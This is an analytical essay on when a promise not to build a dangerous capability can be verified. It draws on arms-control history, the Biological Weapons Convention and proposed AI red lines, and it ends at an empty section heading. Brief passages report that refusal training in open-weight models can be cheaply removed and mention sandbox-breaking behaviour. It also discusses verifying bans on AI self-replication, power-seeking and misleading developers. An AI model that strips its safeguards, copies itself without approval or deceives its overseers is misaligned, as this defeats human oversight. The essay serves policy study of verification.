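# Verifiable refusal of dangerous capabilities: when a promise not to build is credible and when only technical inability is

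## What it takes to believe a refusal

A refusal is a declared decision by a state or an AI developer not to build a given capability. States have refused poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear bombs, usually by treaty. More recently, AI companies have published policies that limit the models they will build or release. In both cases, the people with the most reason to care whether the promise is kept are outsiders, who know much less than the state or company does.

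In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, but it ran a large secret programme to develop them for years afterwards. Its signature looked no different from those of states that meant to comply.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published safety tests of its new language model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a *System Card* (2026). The company treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Outsiders have to decide how far to rely on the company's judgment about novel weapons.

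The Soviet government promised not to do something, whereas Anthropic reported a shortcoming of one model at one date, which a later model may not share. A disclosed limit is a published statement like Anthropic's, that a model cannot do something or stays below a stated threshold. Disclosed limits matter for refusals because a company that has promised not to build something will eventually have to show that its latest model is not that thing.

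A capability is what a weapon, an organisation or an AI model can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a country with a finished bomb in a vault has the capability. The point of construction is the stage when people are building the plant or training the model, before anyone deploys or uses the result. Verification means checks that give an outsider evidence, beyond the builder's word, for judging whether the builder is keeping its promise not to build. Technical inability means lacking the materials, the knowledge or (in a model) the properties that a capability needs. It always depends on money and time, since most states could acquire most weapons with enough of both.

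An outsider might believe a refusal for any of three reasons: the promiser may not want to build, may want to but expect others to catch it in time, or may be unable to build even if it wants to. Real cases usually combine these, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, inspectors may be convinced that a prime minister is sincere without knowing whether they would notice if her successor decided to build.

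### Why a bare promise is weak evidence

A government that has given up germ weapons for good will sign a ban, and so will a government that wants its rivals to give them up while it continues its own program. Signing is about equally easy for both, so an outsider can learn little from the signature about which kind of government he is dealing with. The same is true of a company's statement of intent.

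The economist Thomas Schelling explained how to make a refusal believable in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to take his word for it, since he would still come out ahead at $19,000. Schelling's answer is "make it true". Suppose the buyer makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the contract, the seller can see that his incentives have changed and doesn't need to trust him. Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that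 the book grew from the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

The credibility of a promise depends heavily on who can release the promisor from it. Schelling notes that the seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to call off the bet, so the device works best when the third party is hard to reach. A company's own policy is weaker still, because the company can change it without an outsider's consent, as Anthropic did. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky could cite Anthropic's commitment to pause development when its safety standards required it. By 2026, in a list that the blogger thezvi shared in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin was complaining that the third version of the policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

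A party that refuses a weapon is making what Schelling calls a promise, whereas the house buyer binds himself to get the better of the seller. A promise is a commitment to the other side, and it is needed whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. Credible promises can be hard to make even for honest people. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Even if the prisoner is sincere, the kidnapper cannot rely on the oath, because nothing will hold the prisoner to it once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he broke his word.

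He has a more practical remedy for states. He writes that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness. Neither then has to rely on the other's wishes, because neither can use the island.

The promiser's wishes still matter somewhat, and a sacrifice is better evidence of them than a declaration. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company indifferent to safety would have less reason to accept such a delay. But the public learned of it from Amodei's own blog post, and the company will decide when to end it. According to HuffPost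 Greece's *Anthropic*, the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Candour makes a developer's safety claims a little more credible, though we still have to take the developer's word for them. A claim that developers sometimes decline to make is more credible than one they always make. According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said in its safety assessment of that model that it could not rule out that the model had reached various danger thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold.

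### When the fear of being caught is enough

If the promiser might want to build, the outsider has to ask what would happen to the promiser if it did. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless he also fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He wrote more flatly in a 1961 article that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

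His argument fits into a simplified condition. Let G be what the promiser gains by a breach, p the chance that others catch it in time, and L the loss it then suffers. The prospect of getting caught deters a breach when

G < p × L

If G is 10 and L is 40, to use invented numbers, then p must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. Inspectors who would catch three cheats in ten are good enough, because the expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain of 10. If they would catch only two in ten, the expected loss drops to 8, which is too low. If L is 20, p must exceed 0.5. If L is 10, even a cheat that is certain to be caught ends up no worse off than if it had kept its word.

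This simplified account treats the promiser as a rational calculator who decides once, and it lets a cheat keep G even when caught. If a cheat who is caught in time also loses G, the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L, and the same numbers put the threshold at 0.2. Outsiders rarely know G. The promiser also acts on its own estimates of these values, so excellent inspectors do not deter a government that believes they would miss its cheating.

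For an AI developer, G is largely commercial. Fortune (2026) described the leading companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a competitor's more capable model. G can also grow as others refrain, because the one firm or state that cheats then has no competitors.

For L, Ikle lists, in rising order, the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, and military measures, first those that restore the position that would have existed without the agreement and then those that go further. Schelling adds the loss of future bargains, which he thinks is all that makes many agreements enforceable. He therefore recommends dividing a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each suspects that the other won't pay once the first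 has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep paying.

Better inspection does not ensure that anyone will impose L. Schelling points out that once the forbidden act is done, the party that threatened punishment may have no reason to carry it out, since the punishment hurts both sides. If the limit was vague, both will be glad to find that nobody quite crossed it. Disclosed limits on AI models can be vague in this way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that a still newer model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but wanted to know what kind of higher score would have counted as reaching it.

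### Breakout time

The condition requires catching the promiser in time because a party that has finished building already holds G. It may also have reduced L, because a state with a working weapon can threaten those who would punish it. Schelling advises anyone who expects to be threatened over an act to carry it out before the other side can make the threat.

Suppose a cheat has a 0.2 chance of being discovered before the capability exists and a 0.4 chance of being discovered after. It loses 40 if discovered early, as before, but only 4 if discovered late. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 4 = 9.6, which is less than G, which is 10. The inspectors would expose 60% of violations and still fail to deter them. This is why checks during construction are worth more than checks on finished weapons. Schelling similarly says that threats may have to penalise carrying weapons rather than using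 them.

How early is early enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to go from keeping its refusal to having the capability. Nuclear specialists use the term more narrowly. In The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a former senior safeguards official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, defines it as the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. That is about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent U-235, the fissile isotope. A plant that could produce enough for twelve weapons a year would have a breakout time of one month.

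The figure can be that short because much of the work comes early. Raising natural uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power stations use takes a lot of time and resources, as CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains, and the remaining climb to 90 per cent is quicker. But according to another analysis from The Washington Institute, the usual definition leaves out the time to design and assemble a weapon, and opinions varied widely on how long Iran would need for this. Some thought it would take two years, while others thought Iran might already have done most of the work.

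Technical inability protects outsiders only if breakout time is longer than detection and response time combined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has dismantled its plant and would need twelve months to rebuild it and make a weapon. Inspectors would notice after three months, and other governments would need six more to agree on a response and carry it out, which leaves three months to spare. If the state had kept some of its equipment in storage and needed only eight months, it would still be unable to make a weapon today, but it could finish one a month before the response was complete.

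How much protection inability gives also depends on when detection starts. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) sets aside the case of a state that openly diverts its declared material, because this would itself give timely warning, and concentrates on hidden routes to a weapon. If a plant is hidden, most of the breakout time may pass before anyone starts looking. Inability is therefore seldom enough on its own, and someone also has to watch for the promiser acquiring what it lacks.

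### How an AI model is made

Pretraining is usually the first stage in turning AI research into a product, according to HuffPost Greece. In this stage, computers process an enormous body of text and adjust a language model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it operates, until it predicts text well. Most of the model's knowledge, dangerous or not, enters the weights during pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which they use to teach it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. When they release the model, developers who keep the weights closed run it on computers they control and can screen customers' requests. If they release an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the weights.

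A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that pass a verification programme can apply to use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request in those fields, a different Anthropic model answers instead. Both products still have the capability in their weights as a result of training.

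Closed weights let a developer keep a model's training to decline requests in place. Karnofsky warned in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that anyone who holds the weights might undo it. In an interview published by RAND, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tried this on several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only a small step towards a biological attack. Still, the breakout time between downloading a model that declines dangerous questions and having one that answers them is very short. Some developers have therefore turned to data filtering, leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. Guerra would ideally like a safeguard that resists tampering, but she is unsure whether anyone will ever build one.

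## Telling forbidden work from permitted work

The chance of catching a cheat in time depends partly on whether forbidden work looks different from permitted work. A battleship needs heavy armour and large guns, so an observer can tell one under construction from a freighter. But a government can enrich uranium for a bomb in the same plant that makes fuel for its power stations, so an outsider who finds the plant still doesn't know what it is for.

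People call technology "dual use" if it has both military and civilian applications. Nearly all military technology is dual use, so the label is little help in judging which bans outsiders can check. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two more specific properties matter.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forbidden work from permitted work. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how similar a technology's military and civilian versions are in appearance, development and deployment, and by how fast an owner could convert one into the other. The harder the two versions are to tell apart, the more closely outsiders have to look.

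The more integrated a technology is with civilian industry and other military work, the more an inspection reveals beyond what it is meant to check. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how the country would build its other military drones and how its commercial drones are powered. A nuclear plant has much less to do with the rest of a country's forces, so a visit there reveals little about them.

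### The four combinations

Long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish from space rockets, and little integrated, since about 1970. They were harder to distinguish in 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on them, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened silos, so American intelligence could tell them apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

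Permitted nuclear work is hard to tell from forbidden work, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. States can accept this because nuclear technology is little integrated with the rest of their economy and military, so inspections expose little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal secrets from West Germany's nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider risk to the country's security.

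Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships, but inspecting a shipyard could expose many other military and commercial secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore did not provide for inspections, and the signatories relied on their own intelligence services to watch the yards.

Anti-satellite weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft and highly integrated, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks, which began in 1978, failed. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to go on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal enough about other American systems to create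 "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from machine guns to cyber tools. Five of these changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes in total.

| Distinguishing the military use | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Easy | High | 16 | 16 |
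| Hard | High | 5 | 1 |

The one agreement in the last row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provisions for verification. By this count, distinguishability seems to matter more than integration for whether states agree at all. They reached agreement in all 18 episodes where distinguishing was easy and in 4 of the 11 where it was hard. Integration had more effect on how they checked compliance. Where it was high, they mostly relied on their own intelligence gathering or tightly restricted where and when inspectors could go.

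These counts warrant some caution. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves as either high or low, and used their judgment when a technology's attributes pointed in different directions. Three of the 16 agreements in the third row are controls that victors imposed on a defeated country, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as neutral evidence. They count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their summary of that case mentions no limit that states considered.

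The omissions matter more for AI because they include the hardware closest to it. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they left out components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Both would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty limits either. But states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of a treaty proves little about the technology.

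### When inspection is the danger

Even if inspections can make up for poor distinguishability, a state that has kept its promise might refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Two states may therefore both prefer restraint to an arms race and still find no level of access that is safe for one and sufficient for the other.

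In their model, state A fears that state B will arm. The two divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). B can try to arm at a cost of k, and an attempt succeeds with probability λ. A detects an attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors. Without a deal, A would end up with a and B with b, and B could secure N if it managed to arm. In slightly simplified notation, a deal saves the two of them

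S = 1/(1 − δ) − a − b

and B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − b) − k

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the whole saving S, which is the most A can offer B for keeping its word, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses it if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known, or if the attempt fails but A detects it.

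Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ = 0.9 (which makes the whole stream worth 10), a = 5, b = 3, N = 8, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1. Then S is 2, the right side is 0.8 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so A needs at least a 0.31 chance of detecting an attempt. If its spies and satellites give it only a 0.2 chance, B has to let inspectors in.

But inspectors may raise what A could get by attacking B or racing against it. Call this amount F. The deal also requires that

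1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)b] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side combines what A could get by exploiting what the inspectors saw with what B could get by expelling them and arming. If that exceeds what the two have to share, no division will keep both in the deal. With the same numbers, this happens once F rises above about 6.1. A deal is therefore possible if inspections that detect half of all attempts raise F from 5 to 5.5, but not if any inspection good enough to reassure A would raise F to 7.

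Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave A no such advantage, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

One of the paper's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Its government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed it. In the model's terms, τ was too low without inspectors.

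To raise it enough, inspectors had to visit Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. F would have risen steeply. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

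Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered the regime. That is hard to establish, because if Saddam's government meant to resume its programmes, it had another reason to dislike permanent inspectors. But captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime.

Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection so that it reveals less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed to ban intermediate-range missiles and allow inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round of talks, the Americans suggested access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.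 Both sides knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they signed the treaty in 1987.

Better monitoring from outside can make inspections unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the missile limits of the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe think the main change was that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, regardless of who was watching. If they are right, builders' choices can matter as much as inspectors' equipment. AI developers might then make a refusal easier to check by keeping sensitive work physically separate from other work.

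### Drawing a line through AI

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from outside, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect states to keep that code from rivals, because AI will be used across so much of their armed forces and industry. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI rather than what AI they possess. As they acknowledge, a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. For a refusal to build, regulating use would mean giving up on checks during construction.

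They are judging AI as a whole, however, and an agreement could cover only a small part of it. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans aimed at nuclear bombs. To check a ban on producing fissile material, inspectors would visit a few large, slow-working plants. To check a ban on turning the material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like testing conventional explosives. A proposed limit on AI could likewise be easy or hard to check, depending on which activity it covers.

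Scientists from China and the West offered some lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
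- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. Senior Chinese officials who heard the proposal were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI.

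In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues say a good red line prohibits behaviour that is well defined and measurable, is obviously unacceptable, and can be prohibited by everyone in the same way across countries and over time. An OECD.AI article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests that policymakers make a definition precise enough to test by first marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. "Power-seeking" is difficult to define this way, because a model that acquires more computing power may only be doing what its user asked.

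These criteria are mostly about distinguishability. None of Russell and colleagues' three properties concerns integration, or how much an inspector would learn while checking. Yet even a perfectly clear line is useless if checking it requires giving a rival the developer's secrets. The table compares four candidates on distinguishability and integration. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the computers perform.

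| Proposed line | What an inspector would look at | Lawful work that looks similar | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of FLOP | Chips, electricity use and training records | Running models for customers, scientific simulations, several smaller training runs | The timing and scale of the developer's next models |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | The model's answers and its performance on expert tasks | Teaching biology, vaccine research, chemical safety work | Which dangerous tasks the model does well |
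| No self-replication without human approval | Tests on isolated computers, and records of who authorised each copy | Backups, and routine copying of a model to new servers | How the developer protects its weights |
| No automated AI research without human approval | Research logs showing who chose and ran the experiments | Engineers using a model to write and test code | The developer's research methods and plans |

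Of the four, the limit on training runs is most like a limit on a warship's tonnage. It sets a number, so an inspector does not have to ask what the developer intends. Telling one large run from several small ones or from ordinary business is still a technical problem, and the inspector needs to see some of the work in progress to do it.

Help with weapons is much harder to define. Russell and colleagues admit that whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a novice may give a trained virologist the missing piece. The OECD.AI article's version would require a model, by design, to decline all requests for help with biological weapons. This would restrict the model's behavior without removing its ability to help.

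Self-replication seems easier, and the OECD.AI article presents it as a line that may be possible to define technically because it involves identifiable actions. An inspector can test whether a model can copy itself to another machine. But developers copy models all the time, and a lawful copy may be identical to a forbidden one. The difference is whether a human approved the copying, and the inspector has to look for that approval in the developer's own records.

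The same difficulty is worse for automated research. If an engineer approves a hundred experiments that a model designed, it is unclear whether the engineer is directing the research or just signing off on it. To find out, an inspector would have to read the logs that a competitor would most like to see. Of the four lines, this one seems closest to the dead zone.

The IDAIS scientists want developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The OECD.AI article agrees, comparing developers to nuclear operators, who must show that a plant is safe before they run it. But it concludes that the makers of many current language models probably could not prove this about their systems. Putting the burden of proof on developers would give them a reason to produce better evidence, but outsiders would still need enough access to check it.

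### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

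They deliberately don't endorse any particular line, and their examples apply at different stages. The example on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit deploying a system that helps develop them, so a company could still train and keep one. The self-replication example would prohibit development as well as deployment. Their timetable is also more modest than the deadline suggests, since by the end of 2026 they hoped only for a United Nations resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to launch talks on a binding treaty.

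The campaign's organisers say they held six workshops in its first six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up at each. The campaign also found support inside the United Nations, where the human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

Later that month, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on controlling the most advanced AI models, with the support of 22 political leaders. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked states to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. But the statement is not binding, and as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, it does not specify the thresholds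 that would trigger intervention. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November, just over five weeks before the deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The deadline will very probably pass without agreed red lines, and inspectors cannot check compliance until governments name a threshold.

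### Could a checkable line miss the danger?

If governments capped the size of training runs, a developer could stay under the cap and still train a smaller model, on well-chosen data, that gave dangerous help with a pathogen. Narrow limits in earlier arms treaties had the same weakness. The naval treaties between the world wars held down spending on large warships for over a decade, while the great powers kept arming in other ways. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, which is easy to observe, but left states free to make them.

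A ban can be easy to check because it is broad. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Violations would have been easier to detect because inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The ban would also have kept any country from mechanising its army quickly, but everyone would have had to do without civilian vehicles. A cap on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would work in the same way, and it would also prevent people from building useful models that need such runs.

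An agreement can also draw its line at something other than the dangerous capability itself, as long as nobody can build the capability without crossing that line. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so inspectors who account for the material can learn a good deal without ever seeing a bomb. They don't need to see everything either. Coe and Vaynman defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave inspectors no routine access to military bases, arguing that imperfect monitoring may be enough and that Iran might have found more monitoring too dangerous to accept.

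A cap on the size of AI training runs works only as far as the size of a run predicts whether it will produce dangerous capabilities. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from smaller runs, governments will have to lower the cap. Each reduction would bring more lawful work under inspection and give developers and states more reason to keep inspectors out.

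## Why the ban on biological weapons could not be checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which 189 states have joined, gives inspectors nothing to measure comparable to the weight of uranium or the size of a warship. Under Article I, a member may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war.

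The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A state may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if the type or amount it keeps has no peaceful justification. This purpose test covers germs unknown in 1972, and attacks on crops and livestock as well as on people. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover AI-enabled threats and threats to agriculture and materiel.

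An inspector has to work out the purpose of a laboratory's work, because vaccine makers and weapons makers use much the same equipment, and a scientist who studies how to defend against a germ has to study how it could do harm. Counting stocks helps little, because a laboratory that is allowed a small culture can grow a large one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that staff can clean a site quickly, and that much of what a visitor would see is proprietary. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology is hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

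Some specialists therefore think true verification may be impossible, according to Fluegel (2025), *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. But the purpose test can't be the whole reason, because the later ban on chemical weapons has a similar test and does have inspectors.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, which had run since 1943, without asking any other country to do the same. His government doubted the weapons would be reliable in battle, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging a weapon that poorer countries might be able to afford.

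The United States had given up biological weapons anyway, so it had little to lose from a treaty that bound others only loosely. Britain had proposed a separate ban on them in 1968, while conceding that nobody could verify it in the usual sense. The proposal left chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale, for a later treaty. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, agreed in March 1971 to deal with the two kinds of weapon separately. By August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts that did not provide for inspections.

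Members of the treaty promise to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspects a breach can ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate. But the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto any Council investigation of itself and any collective punishment. Catching a cheat therefore depended on spies and satellites.

The absence of inspectors also hurt the side that kept its promise. The United States destroyed its germ weapons and converted or closed the facilities that made them, which was much stronger evidence of good faith than a signature. Ken Alibek, who later became deputy head of the main civilian organisation in the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. They could see that Nixon had closed some laboratories, but they couldn't tell whether he had opened others.

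### What outsiders could see of the Soviet programme

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1974, two years after it signed the treaty and a year before the treaty took effect. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medical products. It did make some, which helped hide its work on weapons. By Alibek's account, it eventually employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites. The army also ran its own laboratories.

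In the 1970s, American satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what they were for, since a large vaccine plant also needs big fermentation tanks, sealed rooms and guards. A new network of biology institutes was what one would expect of a country trying to catch up in biotechnology.

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where the Soviet army had a laboratory. At least 66 people died, and New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll above 100. Word reached the West through émigrés, and in March 1980 the United States publicly raised its suspicions. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and many American scientists found this explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988.

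To infer a breach, an outsider would have had to show that the victims had breathed the germs in, that the germs came from the laboratory, and that the laboratory was doing more than defensive research. The evidence for the first two became strong only after the Soviet Union fell. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then went to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. But the victims' locations could not show why the laboratory had the germs, because a leak from lawful vaccine research could have left the same pattern.

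Proof of Biopreparat's purpose came from insiders. In October 1989, 15 years after the organisation was founded, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and said that it was a cover for weapons work. Western governments could not infer the programme's full size from his account, because secrecy rules had kept each part from knowing much about the others. It was also hard for them to prove what he said. They raised it privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but Soviet officials went on denying that the programme existed.

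Alibek, who had held a senior post in the programme, left for the United States in 1992 and described it. That year Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Outsiders could now be confident that it had existed, but neither man could prove that the army's laboratories had stopped. New Paradigms Forum says Russia has never properly declared that it ended the programme, and that Vladimir Putin again denies that there was one. The State Department's 2025 report on arms control compliance still raised concerns about Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

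The Soviet Union had the capability for years before anyone detected it. A treaty with inspection rights might have shortened that delay, but the inspectors would have needed to know which of many vaccine plants to visit and what to ask there.

### The visits of the 1990s

After Pasechnik's defection, the British and Americans knew where to go, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw production equipment and test chambers that seemed to go well beyond what vaccine research needed. Their hosts had a peaceful explanation for everything and kept them out of some rooms. Alibek, one of the hosts, later said that staff had hidden evidence and rehearsed their answers before the visit. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, but they had found nothing that the Soviet government had to accept as proof.

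That December, Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited American sites, including a former weapons plant. He found them abandoned or converted and concluded that the Americans had told the truth. By his account, his superiors still wanted the team's report to say that the American programme existed. An inspection can convince the inspectors without convincing the government that sent them, particularly when that government needs an enemy programme to justify its own.

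In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with military sites to follow. British and American teams visited several Russian sites over the next sixteen months. Russian teams, in return, visited commercial plants, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of the American plants, in Indiana, had been built as a germ weapons factory during the Second World War, so a suspicious visitor would have had many questions about it.

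The arrangement broke down over military sites. Russia wanted matching access to Western military facilities, including some outside the United States and Britain, and the three governments could not agree on which sites to include or what visitors could do there. The talks gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Western teams never got into the Russian army laboratories, the sites they most needed reassurance about.

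### Trying to add inspections

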